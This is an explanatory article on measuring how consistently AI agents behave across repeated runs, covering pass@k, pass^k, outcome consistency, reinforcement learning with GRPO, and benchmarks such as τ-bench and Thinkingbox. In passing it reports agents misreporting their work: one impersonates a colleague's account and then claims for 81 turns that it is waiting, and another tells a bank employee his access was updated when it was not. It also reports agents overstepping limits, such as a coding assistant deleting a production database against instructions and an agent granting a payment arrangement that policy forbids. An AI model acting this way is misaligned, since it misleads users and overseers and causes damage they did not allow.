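# Measuring how consistently AI agents behave on long tasks, and what reinforcement learning changes

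## Agents, runs and what consistency means

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions, such as searching a database or running a command, and reading their results. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix software and fill in forms, and a single task can take dozens or hundreds of actions. The same agent, given the same task twice, may succeed once and fail once. Researchers describe this variation in terms of consistency and reliability, but they use both words for several properties that need separate measurements.

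### One task, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes a case in which a customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline's written policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one, which the policy allows.

One complete attempt at this task is a run. In an example run, the agent starts with the policy, a list of tools and the customer's first message. It writes out reasoning that the customer does not see, then calls a tool to look up the reservation. The record shows a basic economy fare. The agent compares this with the policy, tells the customer that a change is impossible and proposes the alternative. The customer agrees, and the agent cancels the old ticket, books the new flight and confirms. Each round in which the agent acts and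 the environment replies is a step. Tool calls and messages to the customer both count as actions. Many current agents run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate thinking before they answer or act.

When the conversation ends, τ-bench compares the final state of the booking database with the one correct end state. This comparison does not use the agent's own account of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction. An agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

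A trajectory is the full record of a run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define it as the sequence of the opening instructions, the model's first response, the environment's reply, the model's second response, and so on to the end. In the simple setups they studied, the model reads everything so far before it writes each new response, so an early mistake can influence every later step.

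A model cannot call a tool by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold (or sometimes the "harness"), supplies the tools, prompts and memory and carries out the actions, so any score measures the model and scaffold together. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a model built for programming, on the same 500 software problems in two scaffolds, it solved 63.5% in one and about 35% in the other.

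Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies between steps, or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. No fixed number of steps makes a task long. They also warn against judging a task's length by its trajectory, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations.

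### Why two runs differ

The most familiar cause of differences between runs is sampling. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so two runs should be identical.

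Repeated runs at temperature 0 usually differ, because computers round when they add numbers, and the order of the additions changes the rounding. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this changes the text a user receives. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The company sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

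Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, also blame rounding, but say the order of addition changes because of how the hardware schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputes the scheduling explanation and has the better evidence. After its engineers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change also slowed the system down, with one test taking 42 seconds instead of 26.

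Rounding errors affect reasoning models most. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most probable next tokens are often nearly tied in these models, so a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and the long chains of thought that follow give the outputs room to diverge. They ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Even when average accuracy varies this little, the result on a particular task can still change from one setup to another.

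Bjarnason and colleagues show that a single different token can lead an agent to a different outcome. They gave a model the same programming task twice at temperature 0, asking it to make a class in the Django web framework easier to iterate over. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched inside one file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

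The customer also adds variation. In τ-bench, another language model plays the customer, following a fixed instruction that the agent never sees. The database behaves identically in every run, but the customer's wording is sampled anew each time, so the customer might accept the cancellation at once in one run and ask several questions first in another. Yao and colleagues wanted this variation because a good agent should cope with it, and they wrote the instructions so that only one end state is correct however the conversation goes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable proxies for people, so their variation may not match that of human customers.

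An agent's results also depend on its environment. An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processor time, and it may fail when they run short. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on these resources than with the strictest limits. Only the limits changed; the model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same. In one task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but it did not measure this formally.

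An evaluator studying the model will treat rounding and memory limits as noise to control, but the airline's customer experiences their effects combined with the model's.

### Four meanings of consistency

Suppose the airline agent handles the same basic economy request ten times. The simplest kind of consistency is **outcome consistency**, which is whether the ten runs end the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores it as (2p − 1)², where p is the per-task success rate, the probability that the agent succeeds at that task in one run. The score is 0 when p is one half and 1 when p is either 0 or 1, so an agent that always fails is scored as perfectly consistent.

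Two agents can have the same average success rate but very different consistency. Suppose one agent always solves the same five of ten tasks and always fails the other five, while another has an even chance on each of the ten. Both average 50%, but outcome consistency is 100% for the first and 0% for the second. The first agent is much easier to use because its owner can learn which five tasks not to give it. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the same research, reports outcome consistency ranging from 30% to 75% across 14 models. An agent that succeeded 77% of the time on every task would score about 30%.

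Consistent failures can make up a large share of an agent's errors. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up several documents. He called a question "consistent-wrong" if the model took at most two different sequences of actions over the ten runs and its most frequent answer was wrong. Such questions made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four, and 25% of those of Llama 3.1 70B, the most variable. The 61% is probably somewhat high, because when Mehta checked the consistent failures on the hardest questions, about 30% were correct answers worded differently. Still, taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that an agent makes every time.

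Mehta's definition also includes a different property, **taking the same actions across runs**. Two runs of the airline task can both end with the right booking even if one checks the policy first and the other looks up the reservation first. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared repeated runs of six models on 19 short tasks. The models mostly chose the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical) but varied more in the details they passed to those tools (0.69). These differences matter a lot to an auditor who has to check that every refund followed the same procedure, but someone who wants ten ideas for a story would want the variation.

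Consistency can also mean **steady success as tasks get longer**. An average over short tasks does not show how well an agent will do on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that the average success of ten open models fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The models' ranking also changed, with GLM-4.5 Air first on short tasks and fourth on very long ones. An agent that always solves a short task and always fails a long one has perfectly consistent outcomes on each task, but its success is not steady as tasks get longer.

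The last meaning, **steady conduct within one run**, can be assessed without repeating the task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing done and the account still under the wrong name. A success rate counts this as a failure, just as it would a run in which the agent stopped early and asked for help. Even a successful run can include bad conduct. Yao and colleagues point out that a τ-bench agent can reach the correct database state and score full marks without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

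All four differ from robustness, which *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as stability when the input or the environment changes. A consistency test repeats the customer's request word for word, because rewording it would test robustness instead.

### Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each run, and the training software adjusts the model so that the choices it made in high-scoring runs become more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final result, for example 1 if the booking is correct and 0 if it is not, so partial progress scores 0. The base model is the model before this training.

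The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts, Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for agents. Older methods train a second network to predict how well a run will go, and GRPO does without one. It samples a group of runs at the same task and compares them with each other. In the simplest version, which *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, run i with reward Rᵢ in a group of G runs gets the advantage

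Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

If two runs out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the successful runs and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the failed runs. It excludes text from the environment. Many versions also divide these values by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

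When training scores a run only at the end, it reinforces every step of a successful run, including the useless ones. *T2SPO* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that makes a pointless search and then buys the right item, and the training reinforces both actions. The problem gets worse as runs get longer, because the single score has to account for more steps, a difficulty that *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also notes.

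GRPO is more directly connected to consistency because it learns only from tasks on which the sampled runs end differently. If all eight runs in a group succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. This gives good reason to expect GRPO to make outcomes steadier, by pushing a task from 50% success towards 100%. There is less reason to expect the agent to start solving tasks it almost never solved before, since a group of eight will rarely contain a success to learn from. Either change raises average success, so a higher average after training does not show which one occurred.

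### One run is what the user gets

A programmer can ask an agent for ten patches, test them and keep one that works. Someone who asks an agent to rebook a flight gets only one run, because repeated attempts could create several bookings. Some actions also make a retry impossible. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They accept much more variation from tools whose output a person reviews than from agents that work unattended.

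An agent's best run can therefore mislead a buyer. In one expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score, 0.80 out of 1, but Qwen's other runs scored lower. Evaluators use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, when one success is enough, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, when every run must succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three runs.

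## Scoring repeated attempts at the same task

The 42% in Anthropic's example is calculated from the agent's true success rate. An evaluator doesn't know that rate and has to estimate both numbers from a few runs of each task.

### Three scores

For a single task with success rate p, the three standard scores are

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k runs fail, so pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds. The formulas assume independent runs, meaning that one run's result doesn't affect another's. A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over its tasks. The two scores are equal when k is 1, and as k grows, pass@k rises while pass^k falls.

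Researchers first used pass@k to score programs written by language models. In 2019 Kulal and colleagues generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) added the estimator that most evaluators now use. In that paper, OpenAI's programming model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written Python problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each.

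Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure how often an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded in about 61% of runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

### Estimating the scores from a few runs

Suppose an agent succeeded in 6 of 8 runs at a task and the evaluator wants to estimate pass^4. The better method is to calculate what fraction of the possible groups of four runs contain only successes. There are 70 ways to choose four runs out of eight, and 15 of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70 = 0.21. The more obvious method, raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, gives a higher estimate of 0.75⁴ = 0.32.

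For n runs with c successes, the general formulas are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and counts as zero when k is larger than n. In the example, pass@4 comes out as 1, because with only two failures every group of four includes a success.

These estimators are unbiased, meaning that if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times, the average estimate would approach the true value. Any group of four runs has probability p⁴ of containing only successes, so the expected fraction of groups that contain only successes is also p⁴.

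The shortcut (c/n)^k overestimates pass^k on average. For a task with p = 0.5, two runs and k = 2, the true pass^2 is 0.25. The observed success rate is 1 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 0 a quarter of the time, so its square averages 0.375. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can count the same success more than once.

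The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives estimates that are too low. Chen and colleagues found that they were still somewhat low even when n was more than five times k. Both shortcuts make repeated runs look more alike than they are, and their errors shrink as n grows, so shortcut scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

Estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k is still a common shortcut. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online explainer, gives the unbiased formula for pass@k but uses this shortcut for pass^k. The error is negligible in its example of 70 successes in 100 runs with k = 3, where the shortcut gives 0.343 and the unbiased estimate is 0.339. It matters a lot with eight runs per task, which is closer to what most evaluators can afford.

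Another mistake is to use the wrong count for n, the number of attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes evaluations that count each test case run on a single program as a separate attempt. A program that passes nine of its ten tests is one failed attempt, and its test results don't show what the model would write on the next attempt.

An agent that can sometimes do a task may still get an estimate of zero. If an agent fails all eight of its runs, the formula gives a pass@k of 0 for every k, but an agent with a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all eight 43% of the time.

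### Two agents with the same average

The table compares two invented agents, each with a pass@1 of 0.60, and a third that never succeeds. The last row shows outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks.

| Score | Always solves the same six tasks in ten | Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| pass@4 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0 |
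| pass^4 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Raising an average success rate of 0.6 to the fourth power gives an estimated pass^4 of 0.13. This is correct for an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt, but for an agent that always solves the same six of ten tasks and fails the rest, the true value is 0.6.

Raising an agent's average success rate to the kth power underestimates pass^k when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always solves one task and solves another 20% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.6, and 0.6^4 is about 0.13, but its pass^4 is (1 + 0.0016)/2, or about 0.50. The easy task contributes 1 to the sum for any k, and the hard task can't contribute less than 0. An evaluator therefore has to compute pass^k for each task and then take the average.

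On real benchmarks, scores calculated from an agent's average success rate differ greatly from measured ones. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, the calculated pass^8 is 0.61⁸, or about 2%, but the measured value is a little under 25%. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on 500 software problems and estimated pass^5 and pass@5. DeepSWE, a model trained for programming, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, which would give a pass^5 of 0.5% and a pass@5 of 88%, but the measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%. Devstral-2's pass@1 of 63.5% would give 10% and 99%, but the measured values were 49.1% and 76.2%. Both agents therefore fall between the two invented ones. They nearly always solve some tasks, nearly always fail others, and have mixed results on the rest.

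Raising the average to the power k gives the probability that the agent will succeed at k different tasks picked at random. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* applies its formula to an airline agent handling three rebooking requests in a row. If those requests come from different customers and vary in difficulty, the average cubed is the right calculation. It shows how often a batch of requests will go through without an error, but not whether the agent would succeed again on the same request.

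Subtracting pass^k from pass@k gives the chance that k runs at the same task include both successes and failures. For DeepSWE, five runs at a task all succeeded 15.5% of the time, all failed 47.1% of the time and were mixed 37.4% of the time. For Devstral-2, the figures were 49.1%, 23.8% and 27.1%. Publishing all three shares helps readers see how much of an agent's failure is consistent and how much is down to chance.

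### Outcome consistency and steady failure

Rabanser and colleagues measure agreement between runs directly. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs end the same way with probability p² + (1 − p)². The score, (2p − 1)², is twice that probability minus 1. A score of 0 means that two runs agree half the time, as often as two fair coin tosses.

This formula counts success and failure equally, so a task with p = 0.1 scores 0.64, the same as a task with p = 0.9. Improvement can also lower the score. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0, even though its pass^k rises. Reports of outcome consistency should therefore always include pass@1 or pass^k.

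When an agent fails the same tasks every time, its failures are easier to work around than intermittent ones, and Rabanser and colleagues add that they are also easier to debug. But people can work around them only if they can recognise those tasks before the agent starts, which is easy on a benchmark and harder with new customer requests.

They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be consistent anyway, which would make a separate score unnecessary. They accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks. Under the formula, the range of possible consistency scores narrows as accuracy approaches 1, so the score is most informative for agents of middling ability. Outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1 when pass@1 is 0.6, but the minimum rises to 0.64 when pass@1 is 0.9 and to 0.96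 when it is 0.99.

With few runs, the measured outcome consistency is too high on average. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p = 0.5, so its true score is 0, and the evaluator makes five runs, as Rabanser and colleagues did. All five runs end the same way with probability 1/16, which gives a score of 1. A four-to-one split has probability 5/16 and scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split has probability 10/16 and scores 0.04. The expected score is therefore 0.2. In general the bias is 4p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of runs, so at p = 0.5 it takes 20 runs to reduce the bias to 0.05.

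An evaluator can remove the bias by comparing every pair of runs. With three successes in five runs, four of the ten pairs agree, so the score is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. A single task can get a negative score this way, but the average over many tasks is unbiased. The score equals 1 − 2(pass@2 − pass^2) when both terms are computed with their unbiased estimators.

Anyone who cites this metric should check which formula produced the number. In their February 2026 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. When the only results are success and failure, the variance always equals that maximum, apart from a small correction for the number of runs. A task with one success in five runs therefore got the same score as a task with three in five, and the formula could only distinguish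 tasks whose runs all had the same result from tasks with mixed results. The (2p − 1)² formula gives those two tasks different scores, 0.36 and 0.04.

### Which score suits which use

When an agent can retry and something reliable checks the results, pass@k is the right score. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of k attempts. Without such a checker, most of the benefit disappears. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick from a hundred attempts. When they instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, an improvement about a sixth as large. A high pass@k doesn't help users if they can't tell the good attempt from the bad ones, or if failed attempts do damage.

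Pass@1 is the chance that an agent succeeds on a single attempt at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts. Pass^k is the better score for an airline whose agent works unattended and receives the same kind of request every day.

Outcome consistency is useful for auditing whether an agent treats identical cases alike. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an insurance agent that approves a claim on one run and denies the same claim on the next. However, a score based only on success and failure can miss differences between decisions. If one run wrongly denies a claim and another pays the wrong amount, both count as failures and therefore as agreement. An auditor should also compare the decisions themselves.

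Readers of most evaluations have more than one of these uses in mind, and Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. All three should come from the same settings, because changing the temperature changes the agent being measured. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and so more likely to include a correct one.

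### Choosing k

For pass@k, the natural choice of k is the number of attempts the user can make and check. For pass^k, it is the number of times a request will recur over a period in which even one failure would be serious. Choosing k is often a judgement call, and it has a large effect on the score. Raising k from 1 to 8 lowers pass^k from 0.9 to 0.43 for a task with p = 0.9, and from 0.99 to 0.92 for one with p = 0.99.

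Very large values of k make both scores less useful. A task that the agent solves in 1% of runs has a pass@100 of 63%, so pass@k mostly shows whether the agent has any chance of solving the task, while pass^k counts only the tasks that the agent almost never fails. Bjarnason and colleagues call the two scores optimistic and pessimistic bounds. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which runs each model eight times per task, treats pass@8 as a ceiling on capability and pass^8 as a floor on consistency. These names are a little misleading, since a larger k would usually raise the ceiling and lower the floor.

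The number of runs, n, also sets an upper limit on k. When k equals n, the estimate of pass^k for each task is either 1 or 0, so one failure in eight runs lowers it from 1 to 0. With k = 4, the same failure lowers it to 0.5. The estimator is unbiased in both cases but noisier when k is close to n, which is why Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem for values of k up to 100. Evaluators can avoid having to justify a single value of k by publishing the whole curve, as *APEX-Accounting* does for k from 1 to 8.

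A strict score can also hide progress. An agent that improves from two successes in eight runs to six in eight still has an estimated pass^8 of 0. To capture such changes, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^k but also compares the number of successes on each task between two settings. *APEX-Accounting* bases its main ranking on partial credit, measured as the share of grading criteria a model meets, averaged over three runs.

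### Does pass^k add anything?

One objection to pass^k is that all these scores are functions of p, so pass^k adds nothing for anyone who knows p for every task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) similarly argues that, under its model of how agents succeed and fail, pass@k and pass^k summarise the same underlying distribution in different ways, and that disagreements about them are mostly about which one to report.

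The objection is correct for a single task with independent runs. It is also a good reason to publish n and c for every task, so that readers can compute whichever score they need. But most benchmark reports give only averages, which hide differences like the one between the two agents with a pass@1 of 0.60. Pass^k restores some of that information in a single number. Evaluators also have to estimate p, and putting that estimate into the formula reintroduces the shortcut's bias.

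When runs share conditions that change over time, the average success rate is not enough to calculate how often they all succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when its server is quiet and 50% of the time when it is busy, and the server is busy on half of all days. Its average success rate is 70%, so four independent runs would all succeed with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24. But four runs on the same day all succeed with probability (0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴)/2, or 0.36. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that, in general, shared variation can only raise pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, above the value calculated from the average. It lists a common prompt template and the state of a cache as possible causes. Testing only on one quiet afternoon would miss this variation, so it helps to spread the runs over several days and record when each one took place.

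## Choosing a benchmark and a way of grading

If repeated runs start from different points, or the grader marks any of them incorrectly, an agent can look more or less consistent than it is.

### What repeated runs need

If an evaluator doesn't restore the database between runs, the agent may face a different task the second time. In τ-bench's basic economy task, for example, the agent might cancel the old ticket and book a new flight in the first run, and the second run would then start with the old ticket already gone. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test environment that prevents this by restoring the same starting records before every run and opening a separate tool session, so no database row, cached result or side effect carries over. Thinkingbox also fixes the date on which the task takes place, which matters when a policy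 depends on how late a payment is.

A reset doesn't help if the agent can find the answers. Rabanser and colleagues closed three such leaks in their scaffold for GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web or reading files, and list them in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where they publish updated scores. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, the paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team also found that a missing software import had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and the scores alone can't distinguish such a fault from an agent that always fails those tasks by itself.

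The grader should accept any valid way of reaching the right result. If it compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, it will fail an agent that does the right things in a different order. Thinkingbox, like τ-bench, instead compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The agent can look things up in any order, ask extra questions or recover from a failed tool call, and still pass if the final records are correct. The comparison also catches side effects, such as a duplicate support ticket or a change to another customer's booking.

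To see how many failures a weaker grader would miss, Li and colleagues searched 79,853 failed runs by 12 models for signs that normally suggest success. In 81% of the runs, the agent had ended the conversation cleanly after changing the records at least once. In 67%, the last tool result was also free of errors, so a grader that looked only for these signs would have passed them. The database comparison showed an extra, unintended change in 43% of the failed runs, often alongside other mistakes.

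Final-state grading ignores what the agent tells the customer. Only 30 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks include a check on the agent's last message. In the others, an agent could issue a refund correctly, tell the customer that it had refused one, and still pass. Li and colleagues accepted this limitation because using a language model to grade the messages would add variation. They also left out tasks with several defensible outcomes, since each task has one correct end state. Work that calls for judgement therefore needs another kind of grader.

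### τ-bench and its answer keys

τ-bench already had a resettable database, final-state grading and a simulated customer in 2024, which is why it could introduce pass^k. It has 165 tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues released in 2025, has 279 and lets the customer as well as the agent act on the shared environment. This adds a source of variation between runs, since the simulated customer's actions can now differ as well as its wording.

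Princeton researchers still test agents on the original τ-bench, along with GAIA. They report that the newest models in their tracker, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on consistency, higher than most of the others, because it fails most tasks every time.

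Some failures on τ-bench come from errors in the benchmark itself. Cuadron and colleagues audited its 50 airline tasks and found errors in 24. A wrong answer key distorts accuracy, but its effect on consistency depends on the kind of error.

Suppose an agent would succeed 80% of the time on each of 50 tasks, which gives an outcome consistency of 0.36. If 24 of the answer keys describe an end state that no correct run can reach, the agent fails those tasks every time. Its pass@1 drops from 80% to 42% and its pass^4 from 41% to 21%, but its outcome consistency rises to 0.67 because a task it always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

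Other errors make a reliable agent look inconsistent. If a policy allows either a refund or a voucher but the answer key accepts only the refund, an agent that chooses each half the time will pass half its runs. Its outcome consistency on that task is 0, even though it served the customer correctly in every run. The worst error is marking a forbidden action as correct, because an agent that breaks the policy every time then gets full marks for both accuracy and consistency.

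These effects differ in direction, so an evaluator can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment and has to repair or remove the faulty tasks. Princeton also scored its agents on a verified subset of tasks without the grading errors. On that subset, almost every agent scored better on safety and on predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

### Thinkingbox

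The 507 tasks in Thinkingbox cover online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. Li and colleagues started from confidential business cases and rebuilt them with invented people and records. In one insurance task, a customer whose $210 payment is seven days late asks for an extension. The policy allows two payment arrangements in 12 months, and she has already had two. The agent has to find this in the records and refuse.

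The team ran 18 models 20 times on every task, which comes to 10,140 runs per model. The table shows six of them.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) | 67 |
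| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but Astra had mixed results on 129 tasks and Kimi-K3 on 408. Astra therefore suits unattended work on tasks it reliably solves, while Kimi-K3 suits work where results can be checked and failed attempts retried.

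Claude Opus 5 failed about 3,400 runs, and 62% of those failures were on tasks it never solved. For Kimi-K3, the share was 14%. More attempts would therefore help Kimi-K3 much more than Opus 5.

The published pass^20 figures probably mix two formulas, so the counts of tasks are safer to compare. Li and colleagues say they used the shortcut (c/n)^k because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. With 20 runs and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs. The shortcut raises Kimi-K3's result from 13.4% to 17.6% and GPT-5.4's from 25.2% to 30.6%. But Claude Opus 5's published figure exactly matches the unbiased estimate. The shortcut could give that number only if the model had no tasks with 17, 18 or 19 successes, which is unlikely.

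The counts also help check the answer keys. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so at most 31 tasks, or 6%, can have an unreachable end state. This doesn't rule out keys that reward the wrong action. People have to read the runs to find those, and Li and colleagues report that they inspected every task by hand. They also confirmed that the grader fails an agent that does nothing, which would otherwise pass some tasks with perfect consistency.

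An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of retail runs but only 50% of hotel-booking runs, where GPT-5.4 led with 68%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of retail runs and 8% of car-insurance runs. A buyer should look first at the score for the kind of work closest to the intended use.

A benchmark also has to be hard enough to show differences between models. Li and colleagues ran eight models on HumanEval+, which adds tests to the 164 Python problems Chen and colleagues used to evaluate Codex. Every model had a pass@1 between 91% and 95%, while the same eight ranged from 19% to 67% on Thinkingbox. For 88% of the Python problems, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all five runs. That result alone would give little reason to expect its inconsistency on business workflows.

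### How the runs failed

Li and colleagues sorted failed runs into four types with a fixed set of rules. The shares below are averages over 14 models.

| Type of failure | What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | The agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup | 79.9% |
| Wrong state update | The agent changed the records, but they ended up wrong | 10.3% |
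| Incomplete user resolution | The agent ended with an unfinished or contradictory reply, or without a required confirmation | 7.0% |
| No state-changing action | The agent never made a change that the task required | 2.9% |

In a typical tool failure, a bank employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for write access. The agent tried to grant it and got an error, because the employee already had an account on the panel. The correct procedure was to remove the old access, grant the new access and record the change in a ticket. The agent did none of this but told him it had updated his access.

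In the late insurance payment case, one agent made a wrong state update. It looked up the customer's history, saw the two earlier arrangements, and granted a third anyway. All its tool calls worked, so the mistake would not have appeared in an error log.

The 80% share for tool usage partly reflects the order of the rules. Each failed run gets only one label, and the rules check for tool problems first. If an agent fails to recover from an error and later changes the wrong record, the run counts only as a tool failure. The figures also pool all failed runs, so they don't show whether an agent makes a given kind of mistake every time or only occasionally. An evaluator would have to compare the labels across the 20 runs of each task to find out.

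### Checking the simulated customer

In Thinkingbox, the language model GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer for every agent. The opening message is always the same. After that, the model receives the visible conversation and a list of facts about the customer, which it may reveal only when the agent asks. Its instructions forbid it to invent names, numbers or dates, and it can send at most ten replies. The wording of its replies still varies from run to run, as in τ-bench.

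Li and colleagues tested whether the simulated customer kept to the facts it was given. They sampled 1,000 conversations from each of 15 sets of runs, most of which came from different models. The sample contained 19,390 customer replies after the opening messages. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, separately judged whether each reply contradicted the available information or contained an unsupported claim that could affect the task. When their judgments differed, they debated for up to five rounds. The two models flagged 6.3% of the replies.

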